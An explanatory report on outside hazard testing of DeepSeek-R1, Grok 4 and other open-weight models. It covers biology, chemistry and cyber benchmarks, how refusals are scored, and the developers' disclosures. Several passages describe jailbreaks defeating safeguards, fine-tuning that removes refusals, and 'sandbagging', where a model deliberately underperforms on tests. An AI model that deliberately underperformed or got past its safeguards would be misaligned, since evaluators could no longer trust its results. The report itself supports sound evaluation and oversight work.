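# Outside hazard testing of DeepSeek, Grok and open-weight AI models released without a published risk determination

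## Capability thresholds, public hazard tests and why outsiders run them

Companies that build large AI models usually test them before release, including for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. Some companies set a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. For each new model, they then publish a threshold determination, a reasoned statement on whether the model has reached that level. It normally appears in the model card (or system card), the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

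Some companies release powerful models without publishing a risk determination. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, as did Elon Musk's company xAI with Grok 4 that July. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, and the developer cannot take them back. Nonprofits, companies, Chinese institutes and the US and British governments have since tested these models, often with hazard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that measure knowledge or skill useful for biological, chemical or cyber harm.

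Outsiders run hazard tests partly because nobody else has published a result. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, give another reason that applies even to developers who publish. A company has an incentive to test lightly because a worrying result brings delay and extra safeguards, so a third party's results may deserve more trust. Public tests also let people compare models. A developer tends to run its private evaluations only on its own models, so almost nobody learns how a rival's model would have done, but anyone can put the same public questions to DeepSeek, Grok and GPT.

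### What a threshold determination contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the parts of a capability threshold most plainly, and OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". The help has to go beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The definition is based on a threat scenario, in this case terrorism by non-state groups using known agents.

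OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers and sets an "indicative threshold" for each evaluation beforehand, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the dangerous level. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two of OpenAI's open-weight models, describes one such evaluation. PhD scientists wrote out 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online, with three questions on each about an error that spoils the experiment. Twelve PhD experts then took the test, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. Every model it tested scored below that.

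OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers a model's test scores alongside other evidence, including how sound the tests were, because a score alone does not determine whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can find that it has or has not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies and consultation with outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. If the finding is "High", the company must have security controls and protections against misuse in place before it releases the model. OpenAI also commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning.

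A developer's judgement of whether a model has reached a threshold can change within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the higher "Critical" level for cyber. One way to meet that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold and announced the model's release with strengthened protections. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first.

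Other developers take different approaches. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and ties it to filters, access controls and security measures, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM, a small open-weight coding model, with three open-weight models from 2025. It places CWM within the "moderate" risk level on the ground that it scored at or below the others, although CWM beat Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by five points on one laboratory test. Such a comparison can show what a release adds to the models people can already download, but not how dangerous those models are.

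The nonprofit evaluator METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of those policies include capability thresholds. When a developer publishes neither a threshold nor a risk determination, outsiders can still run the tests, but they cannot supply the safeguards and have to use someone else's threshold if they want one.

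### The tests that recur

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the easiest of these tests to run. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published its 4,157 multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*: 2,225 on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. Later testers often use slightly smaller sets, with 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions. A public list of dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, so the experts who wrote WMDP asked about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of dangerous knowledge. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on those as on the public questions, both before and after the researchers trained them to remove hazardous knowledge. This is decent but limited evidence that scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of more dangerous material.

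The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions, many of which include an image, concern practical problems in virology lab work, the sort of thing people learn by doing and rarely write down. Test-takers must select all the correct statements from a list and no incorrect ones. SecureBio does not publish the questions online. Some testers, including Meta, use a text-only subset of 101 questions.

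FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to automate scientific research, built LAB-Bench to test whether models could be useful assistants in biology, not to measure danger. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques 2024) describes 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. Hazard testers use a few of these categories, chiefly ProtocolQA (find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure), SeqQA (work with DNA and protein sequences), FigQA (read scientific figures) and the Cloning Scenarios, 41 multi-step problems that should each take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. A model may decline a question, so LAB-Bench measures both accuracy, the share of all questions the model gets right, and precision, the share of attempted questions it gets right.

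BioLP-Bench, which Igor Ivanov published in 2024, is similar to ProtocolQA but much harder. The model reads a common laboratory protocol containing one planted mistake that would make the experiment fail and other changes that would not. It has to name the mistake in its own words, without answer choices. The protocols cover eleven techniques, from DNA sequencing to viral infection.

The usual public test of cyber capability is *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). It collects 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. In one task, the files of a login page expose the administrator's password, and a programming error lets an attacker get past the one-time code. The model works as an agent, typing commands into a Linux machine, reading the output and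 trying again. Testers score it on whether it retrieves the flag, though they can also break a task into graded steps for partial credit.

| Test | Scoring | Human baseline | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | One right answer in four; guessing earns 25% | None standard; later researchers supplied one for biology | Open |
| VCT | Credit only for the exact set of correct statements | 22.1%, expert virologists | Gated |
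| LAB-Bench | Multiple choice with the option to decline; accuracy and precision | Differs by category; 79% on ProtocolQA | 80% open, 20% held back |
| BioLP-Bench | Another model grades a free-text answer | 38.4% | Open |
| Cybench | Flag or no flag, with optional graded steps | No percentage; the first human team needed from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, depending on the task | Open |

The public hazard tests barely cover chemistry. WMDP has 412 chemistry questions, a tenth of the benchmark, and only 78 of them concern synthesis. None of the other four tests is about chemistry. Developers' own testing is often no broader. Of the eleven chemical and biological tests that Meta ran on CWM, only WMDP's chemistry part is devoted to chemistry. OpenAI uses biology evaluations as the indicator for its whole biological and chemical category, reasoning that biological threats are potentially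 more severe. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own chemistry question set, on which experts average 48%, but the set is private. So when outsiders report on a model's "chemical and biological" hazards, they have usually either tested chemistry with about 400 multiple-choice questions or not tested it at all.

### How an outside run works

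Hosted access, through the developer's own service, is quick and is the only option for closed models. But it tests the whole product, and many developers run filters and monitoring around the model (system-level safeguards) that may block a question before the model receives it. The developer can also replace the model with a new version at any time. Testers can instead run an open-weight model on their own machines. This requires suitable hardware, but it gives them a fixed copy without the developer's filters, on which others can repeat the test.

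Self-hosting also permits fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's refusals or improve its skills. OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what testing should include when a developer plans to release the weights, because people who misuse the model will be able to do it. Meta left it out of the CWM tests because it assumed that people misusing the model would not be experts in model development. That assumption seems too optimistic, since Meta's report on the tests cites work that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 in minutes.

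Next the tester plans the elicitation, choosing the prompts, tools, settings and computing budget meant to draw out the model's best performance. The wording of the prompt may matter little on question-and-answer tests. When Meta tried six system prompts (standing instructions placed before the question), CWM's score on VCT ranged from 20.2% to 24.0%. The number of attempts can matter much more. On Cybench, Meta gave each model ten tries at every task and counted a success if any one of them worked. CWM solved 10 of the 40 tasks this way, but a tester who allowed only one try could easily have reported fewer. Zhang and colleagues found that a fuller terminal and web search helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o, so no set-up is neutral across all models. OpenAI regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and an outsider with a modest budget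 may get a result well below the model's actual ability.

Whoever scores the test also has to decide how to count refusals. In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, human experts average 50%. Model A refuses 80 questions and gets 90 of the other 120 right. Model B answers all 200 and gets 110 right.

| | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 200 = 45% | 90 of 120 = 75% |
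| Model B | 110 of 200 = 55% | 110 of 200 = 55% |
| Human experts | 50% | 50% |

Model A scores below both the experts and model B under the first rule, but at least 20 points above both under the second. Neither figure measures its ability on the full test. If it had answered all 80 refused questions, its score could have been anywhere from 45% (all wrong) to 85% (all right). In general, with *N* questions, *R* refusals and *C* correct answers, the first rule gives *C*/*N* and the second gives *C*/(*N* − *R*). The score the model would get if it answered everything lies between *C*/*N* and (*C* + *R*)/*N*. The gap between those bounds is the refusal rate, *R*/*N*, which is the share of requests that a model or its filters decline, so a score published without that rate is hard to use.

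Leaving refusals out of the score can also make a weak model look better than it is. Rodriques noticed that some models got above-chance precision on the Cloning Scenarios by declining the hard questions and guessing at the easy ones, without knowing how to work out any of them. The cleanest remedy, found in OpenAI's framework, is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses. If that isn't possible, a tester can publish scores with and without refusals.

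Refusals may distort scores only slightly when testers host the weights themselves. In Meta's runs, three of the four models refused almost nothing. The highest refusal rate was 3.75%, for gpt-oss-120b on a private biology test, which could shift that score by about three points. Partial refusals are a bigger problem. On some Cybench tasks, gpt-oss-120b gave general advice instead of carrying out the steps. Meta thinks this may partly explain why the model solved none of the hard tasks, and a count of refusals would miss it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, advises testers to check whether a low score comes from inability, refusal or "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms.

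The last step is to compare the model's score with those of people and other models. The human scores need to be interpreted with care. The virologists who averaged 22.1% on VCT had the internet and answered questions in their own sub-fields, so a model that beats them has outperformed relevant experts, at least at answering questions. For BioLP-Bench, Ivanov could not afford senior scientists and used graduate students. The LAB-Bench volunteers could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had no tools. Even so, Rodriques warns that the human baseline on the Cloning Scenarios may be unreasonably low, because many of the volunteers did not think the problems were worth their time.

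Small tests are also noisy. CWM scored 23.8% on the 101 text-only VCT questions, with a margin of 6.2 points either way, against an expert figure of 22%. At most, this result shows that CWM is about as good as an expert at this kind of question.

How models compare depends heavily on the choice of test. In Meta's results, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b score 86.4% and 86.3% on the biology part of WMDP, but 15.9% and 25.0% on BioLP-Bench, and 27.3% and 40.7% on VCT. The two models are nearly indistinguishable on WMDP because the test is saturated. Ho and Berg judged in June 2025 that WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated and that VCT was not yet. An outsider who reports only WMDP will therefore find little difference between most recent models.

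### Ability, willingness and risk

Discussions of these models tend to conflate what a model can do, what it will agree to do, and whether its release raises the risk of harm in the world. Benchmark scores give evidence about the first and refusal rates about the second, but neither measures the third. A model might comply with every request for a weapon recipe but get the chemistry wrong. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

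Willingness is also the least stable of the three. UK AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, although one took about 40 times as much expert effort as a model released six months earlier. Bypassing an open-weight model's safeguards can take trivial effort, since the user controls the weights. A high refusal rate on DeepSeek's own website would therefore be weak evidence of what a determined person could get from a downloaded copy.

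The third question is about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as web search. Measuring uplift requires human participants. In trials described by the Frontier Model Forum, novices attempt a simulation of the key steps of an attack, with and without the model, and testers compare the success rates. Such trials are slow and expensive, and outsiders mostly run benchmarks instead. In biology, these benchmarks leave out physical obstacles such as the need for hands-on skill and access to a laboratory.

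A benchmark score can be used as "rule-out" evidence, where a low score suggests that a model is safe, or as "rule-in" evidence, where a high score proves it dangerous. Li and colleagues addressed this distinction when they published WMDP. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help a weapon-maker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together into a workable sequence of steps, because knowledge is necessary for the harm but not sufficient. They suggested that a high scorer could then be examined more fully, for instance by biosecurity experts, which makes the benchmark a screening test.

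A hypothetical example illustrates the asymmetry between low and high scores. Suppose an analyst initially gives a model a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that all dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would score high. A low score then reduces the chance to zero, while a high score raises it to 36%, which is useful evidence but far from proof. If the benchmark saturates and 95% of harmless models also score high, a high score raises the chance only from 10% to 10.5%. It is then almost useless as evidence of danger, but a low score, though rare, would be as reassuring as before.

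Public test questions also make high scores less reliable, because the questions can leak into a model's training data and the model may then remember the answers. FutureHouse keeps a fifth of LAB-Bench private to detect this leakage, and Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions for Cybench to limit it. Leakage doesn't undermine a low score, but refusals, poor prompts, too few attempts and sandbagging all push scores down and can make a low score falsely reassuring. An outsider therefore has to work hard to draw out a model's full capabilities before clearing it.

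Cyber tests are a partial exception, because an agent that captures a flag has carried out an attack, if only on a practice target. This shows that the agent has the skill, but not that it could get through a company network with staff watching for intruders. Meta lists that scenario among the things its own cyber tests left out.

As models get stronger, tests stop being able to rule out dangerous capabilities. Ho and Berg write that Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold for weapons assistance. They thought the decision was largely justified, even though the tests fell well short of proving danger. OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra in August 2026. A developer with a threshold and safeguards ready has reason enough to act when it can't rule out danger. An outsider who gets the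 same result on someone else's model can only publish the score, and the developer still decides on safeguards.

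## January to August 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and the first outside biology scores

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper on how it had trained the model to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives results on 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, coding, mathematics and Chinese. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on the mathematics tests. None of the benchmarks tests for hazards. The closest is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which R1 scored 71.5% and o1 75.7%. R1 could evidently answer many advanced science questions, but this is little evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

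The DeepSeek-R1 paper covers safety in a few sentences. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek trained R1 for "harmlessness", checking both its reasoning and its final answers for harmful content. The only effect DeepSeek measured was a lower score on a Chinese factual quiz. R1 began declining some questions and scored 63.7%, when it could have scored over 70% without the safety training. DeepSeek did not measure how much harmful output the training prevented. It published no capability threshold, no determination of whether R1 had reached one, and no refusal rate for harmful requests.

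The release also included seven models besides R1. One was R1-Zero, an experimental version that, like R1, anyone could download. DeepSeek had rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format and had given it no harmlessness training.

On 28 January, the Carnegie Endowment published *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer 2025), which placed DeepSeek among Chinese companies whose safety promises were becoming more like those of Western companies. But DeepSeek released R1 without the document in which a Western developer would normally report its hazard tests.

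### Amodei's statement

Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, gave the first prominent outside verdict on DeepSeek and bioweapons in an interview that Jordan Schneider's *ChinaTalk* (2025) released on 5 February. He said Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

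Amodei's answer conflates ability with willingness. He described a test of whether the model can produce rare and dangerous information, but the result he gave was about whether it was willing to do so. He didn't say how many questions Anthropic had asked, how many answers were accurate, which DeepSeek model it had tested or how other models had done. Anthropic released no data with the statement.

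Amodei said in the same answer that the models available then were not "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the concern seriously before that happened.

Chinese commentators objected to the judge. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* translated several of their posts from WeChat. One called Amodei a long-time rival of China's AI industry and accused him of double standards. Another accepted that AI safety matters but warned against people who use it as a shield for "technological hegemony". They had a point about his interests. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei spent much of the interview arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. None of this makes his claim false, but it does mean that the claim needed evidence other people could check.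 R1's weights were public, so anyone could have repeated the test if Anthropic had shared the questions. (There are good reasons not to share questions about bioweapons, but a question count and a refusal rate would have given nothing away.)

Seven months later, in September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave figures in *Questions for the Record* (Clark 2025), his answers to follow-up questions from members of a US House committee to which he had testified in June. Anthropic had tested R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update, on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which subject-matter experts had rated "concerning". R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

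The gap between 4 and 12 is probably real even on so small a test, because two models equally likely to refuse would differ this much only about 3% of the time. But the contrast is much smaller than "no blocks whatsoever" suggests. The member of Congress who asked Clark the question had said that US models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, but by Anthropic's own count the Claude models answered about half of them.

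Clark reported that R1-0528 did about as well as the original R1 in biology and that neither had capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". Anthropic's position was therefore that R1 would readily answer dangerous questions but couldn't yet add much to the danger. Clark still urged Congress to keep advanced chips from DeepSeek. He also pointed out that DeepSeek, unlike the major US developers, had published no policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

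### DeepSeek's own safety report

DeepSeek published a safety report in September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*. By then, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

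The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the system-level safeguards on DeepSeek's own service. Software compares each user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which checks it against eleven written standards to determine whether the answer should be retracted. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system.

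For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in each of 28 categories of harm and translated them from Chinese into English, making 1,120 in total across the two languages. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round a model's safety training.

| Model | Unsafe answers, asked directly | Unsafe answers, with a jailbreak |
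|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (open-weight) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek's own figures partly support Amodei. The downloaded model refused only 5.6% of the direct questions, although it answered most of them safely. With a jailbreak, it did far worse than any of the others. US government testers reached a similar conclusion about jailbreaks the same month. DeepSeek acknowledged that open-weight models face worse jailbreak problems and advised developers to add a risk-control system like its own. This is sensible advice for a company building a product on R1, but it doesn't stop someone who wants the harmful answer.

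DeepSeek's commentary is in places more favourable than its data support. It rates R1 as exceptionally good at handling questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, which is true only with risk control switched on. Without it, 28.9% of R1's answers in that group were unsafe, more than for any other model in the comparison. R1 also did badly on HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, scoring 35.0% without risk control. DeepSeek attributed this to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

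The safety report contains no threshold determination and no dangerous-capability test on which to base one. All of its tests concern what R1 will say, and none measures whether a harmful answer is correct or useful. None of the 28 categories is dedicated to biological or chemical weapons. The closest thing in the eleven standards is a ban on advice about making dangerous items, from ammunition to "controlled biochemicals".

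DeepSeek may have done more testing in private. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries news, relayed a claim by an unnamed person that the company had evaluated its models for "frontier risks" such as self-replication and offensive cyber skills. Biology was not among the subjects listed. DeepSeek did not disclose any findings or dates, or identify the models. DIGITIMES explained such silence by saying that a Chinese company may have trouble with regulators and investors if it publicises its model's risks.

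Fang Liang, an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance, told tech360.tv that the published report gave more "granular" detail about DeepSeek's testing. A later critique on Springer Nature's community site, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, listed the limited safety evaluations among the *Nature* paper's faults and called for independent audits.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which compares models' answers with experts', along with its first results. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the test was built. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was nearly six), and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited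 each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322. The test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, but leaves out a small amount of material that SecureBio thought too hazardous.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 43.8%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%, while the virologists averaged 22.1%. When SecureBio compared o3 with the virologists on the questions they had answered, o3 beat 94% of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. The public had therefore been using models at this level for more than a year, and nobody had known because the test didn't exist.

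The answer key for each question is a consensus among a few virologists, and individual virologists matched it less often than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio thinks the models do better because their training data contain knowledge from the whole field. It also found some questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the key, so the key may not always be right. The models still outscored the virologists on the same key, but "better than an expert" here means better at predicting what a group of experts would agree on.

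SecureBio cautioned that VCT doesn't measure hazard as such, because it tests standard techniques that laboratories use every day for good purposes. SecureBio also partly agreed with the objection that a person needs considerable expertise even to ask such questions. But it answered that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems that beginners then need an expert's help with.

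Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott went much further, arguing in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) that public models with these skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". They reasoned that only a few hundred people come from top virology programmes, and none of them has wanted to start a pandemic, but if hundreds of millions of people have the same skills through a chatbot, the chance that one of them will try is far higher. The argument is weak where it treats a chatbot's advice as equivalent to a virologist's skills. Good troubleshooting advice doesn't supply manual skill or a laboratory, and VCT can't show how far it makes up for lacking them. SecureBio said that it and others would soon study whether AI help improves results in real laboratories.

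Both groups wanted developers to stop public models from giving expert help with the most dangerous methods, while still allowing legitimate researchers to get that help. AI Frontiers proposed that developers turn filters on by default and off for vetted users. That could work for o3, which people can use only through OpenAI, but not for R1, because anyone can download its weights and run it without going through a company.

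VCT's first round included DeepSeek, according to eWeek, but SecureBio's announcement gives scores only for closed models. A model like R1, which reads only text, can take only the 101 text-only questions, so its score is not directly comparable with o3's 43.8% on the full test. The text-only questions don't seem any easier for people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a later 279-question version of VCT, gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only part.

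### OpenAI's comparison of open-weight models

OpenAI ran DeepSeek's model on the text-only part of VCT that summer, as it prepared to release its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. To learn how dangerous malicious users could make gpt-oss, it fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and never to refuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared this copy with three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

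| Test | Human reference | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the rivals |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, without answer choices | 54% | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Tacit Knowledge (multiple choice on the stages of making a biological threat) | 80% | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers on the same stages) | About 20% | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (the 52 unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | Clearly better than the rivals |
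| Four SecureBio tests, including VCT | 22% on the full VCT | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing, on average |

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the SecureBio tests. On most of OpenAI's own tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of the ordinary version of gpt-oss without web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download, but would not significantly advance it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model in August.

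OpenAI had as much of a stake in the results as Anthropic had in February, since it was testing competitors' models to justify releasing its own. But it described its tests and reported a result that weakens its case. Even the ordinary gpt-oss beat the competitors' models on TroubleshootingBench by a statistically significant margin. The benchmark uses unpublished protocols that a model could not have memorised, so it is arguably the best of the internal tests for comparing real ability. By that measure, gpt-oss did advance the open-weight frontier, although it still scored below the experts.

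OpenAI's comparison, like Meta's for CWM, does not show how dangerous the existing models were. None of the three rivals was released with a threshold determination, and DeepSeek's September report did not include one either. If R1-0528 could have given a novice serious help with a weapon, gpt-oss could have given the same help and still have "added little".

OpenAI's results don't show that the rival models were safe either. OpenAI neither fine-tuned them nor gave them the same tools as gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. The bias is harmless when measuring what gpt-oss added, because stronger rivals would make that addition even smaller. But it matters a great deal when judging how dangerous open-weight models had become, since OpenAI had tried hard to raise the scores of only one of the four models.

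OpenAI also had an argument that didn't depend on the rivals. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on every internal biology test except Tacit Knowledge, where it was one point ahead, and OpenAI had determined that o3 was below its "High" threshold. This is the better argument, but it depends on OpenAI being right about o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists in April. Both findings can be right, since answering troubleshooting questions better than experts is different from enabling a novice to create a known threat. Still, Hendrycks and Hiscott had complained that same month that companies were setting their thresholds for concern so high that an actual virologist might not reach them.

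Judging each release against the last can also miss a gradual rise in risk. Suppose that a score of 70 on a test marks real danger and that the best open-weight model scores 58. Four developers in turn each release a model three points better than the best one available. Each can truthfully say that it has added little, but the fourth model scores 70. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could push open-weight models to "High" or "Critical" without any one of them making a clear jump. They recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk, which requires each developer to have a threshold and test its own model against it.

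## July to September 2025: Grok 4 is released without a safety report

xAI had published a draft framework with example thresholds in February 2025, but it applied only to future models. When the company launched Grok 4 on 9 July, it released neither hazard-test results nor a model card, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out the next day. The public soon learned how Grok 4 compared with its rivals in general ability, because the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis put it at the top of its ranking, as Scientific American reported. Nobody outside xAI could tell how well it answered questions about viruses or chemical weapons, though anyone could use it for $30 a month.

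xAI had promised more than this. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include disclosing what a model can do and being open about risk assessments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a system card for Grok 4 existed or would appear. xAI didn't answer.

### Rivals object and an adviser replies

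The most prominent critics worked for xAI's competitors and spoke up just after an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on X, for which xAI apologised. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* quotes Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI. Barak said he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor, but he objected that xAI had released no system card and no information about dangerous-capability tests. He added that even DeepSeek's R1, which is easy to jailbreak, at least sometimes needs a jailbreak.

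According to Al-Sibai, Barak also named DeepSeek among the companies that customarily publish system cards, although DeepSeek had not yet published its safety report on R1.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI also had problems (both had released models before their model cards), but said that they at least did some testing before release and wrote up the findings. He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results showed a need for extra safeguards.

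Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X that it was "false" to say the company had run no dangerous-capability tests. He gave no results. The model card later confirmed that xAI had run such tests, but it gives no dates for them, and its figures describe the versions of Grok 4 on sale in August. It therefore doesn't show how much testing xAI did before the launch.

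Hendrycks also co-authored VCT. In April he had argued that public models with expert virology skills are dangerous. By that argument, the public needed to know Grok 4's score on the test, but did not learn it until 20 August.

### Six weeks without a published outside score

No outside group appears to have published a hazard-benchmark score for Grok 4 between its launch and the release of its model card. Artificial Analysis measured general ability. The security company SplxAI compared Grok 4 with GPT-4o and reported in *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* that Grok 4 had failed key safety checks, though these do not seem to have included a hazard benchmark. SplxAI also described how it had hardened the model for business use, so it stood to gain from a bad result.

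Other people simply typed in requests, and several reported that Grok 4 gave harmful answers with little or no resistance. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #125*, a weekly roundup of AI news, wrote that xAI then added a few very basic safeguards, which did not stop the methods that were already public. These informal trials were decent evidence that Grok 4 would answer harmful requests, but not of how capable it was.

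The lack of a proper test is a little surprising, since most of the usual hazard benchmarks are open and developers could use Grok 4 through xAI's paid programming interface (API). Outside testers would have had to deal with whatever filters xAI had in place that week, but by most accounts these would not have interfered much.

### The scores

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives results for two versions: the API version, which businesses build on, and the web version in xAI's consumer apps. The draft framework that xAI (2025) had published in February supplies the example thresholds in the last column.

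| Test | API version | Web version | Human baseline | Example threshold in the February draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 87% | 88% | None given | 65% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 83% | 85% | None given | None |
| WMDP, cyber | 79% | Not reported | None given | 50% |
| BioLP-Bench | 47% | 44% | 38.4% | 20% |
| VCT, text-only questions | 60% | 71% | 22.1% (full test) | 15% |
| Cybench | 43% | Not reported | None given | 30% |

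The VCT result is the most informative. The test has about 100 text-only questions, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, which still leaves Grok 4 far ahead of the virologists. xAI did not explain why the web version scored 11 points higher than the API version. Access to web search is one possible reason.

Of the other biology benchmarks, WMDP was already largely saturated. xAI called Grok 4's performance on BioLP-Bench "superhuman", but the human baseline came from graduate students. The Cybench figure corresponds to 17 of the 40 tasks, and the card does not give how many attempts Grok 4 had at each.

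xAI rightly removed Grok 4's safeguards for all these tests, but the card is thin on other aspects of elicitation. It contains no margins of error and almost nothing about prompts, and xAI did not specify whether "safeguards" included the model's safety training or only the filters and standing instructions around it.

xAI did not play down the biology results. It named biology as the area of highest concern and wrote that Grok 4's abilities there significantly exceeded human expert baselines. It even cited research for the view that leading models significantly lower the barrier to making bioweapons. It also warned that a high score shows a greater capability to enable weapons development and not necessarily a greater risk. Because of the biology and chemistry results, xAI put filters on all its products to block detailed help with the main steps towards a weapon. With these and its other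 safeguards in place, it judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low.

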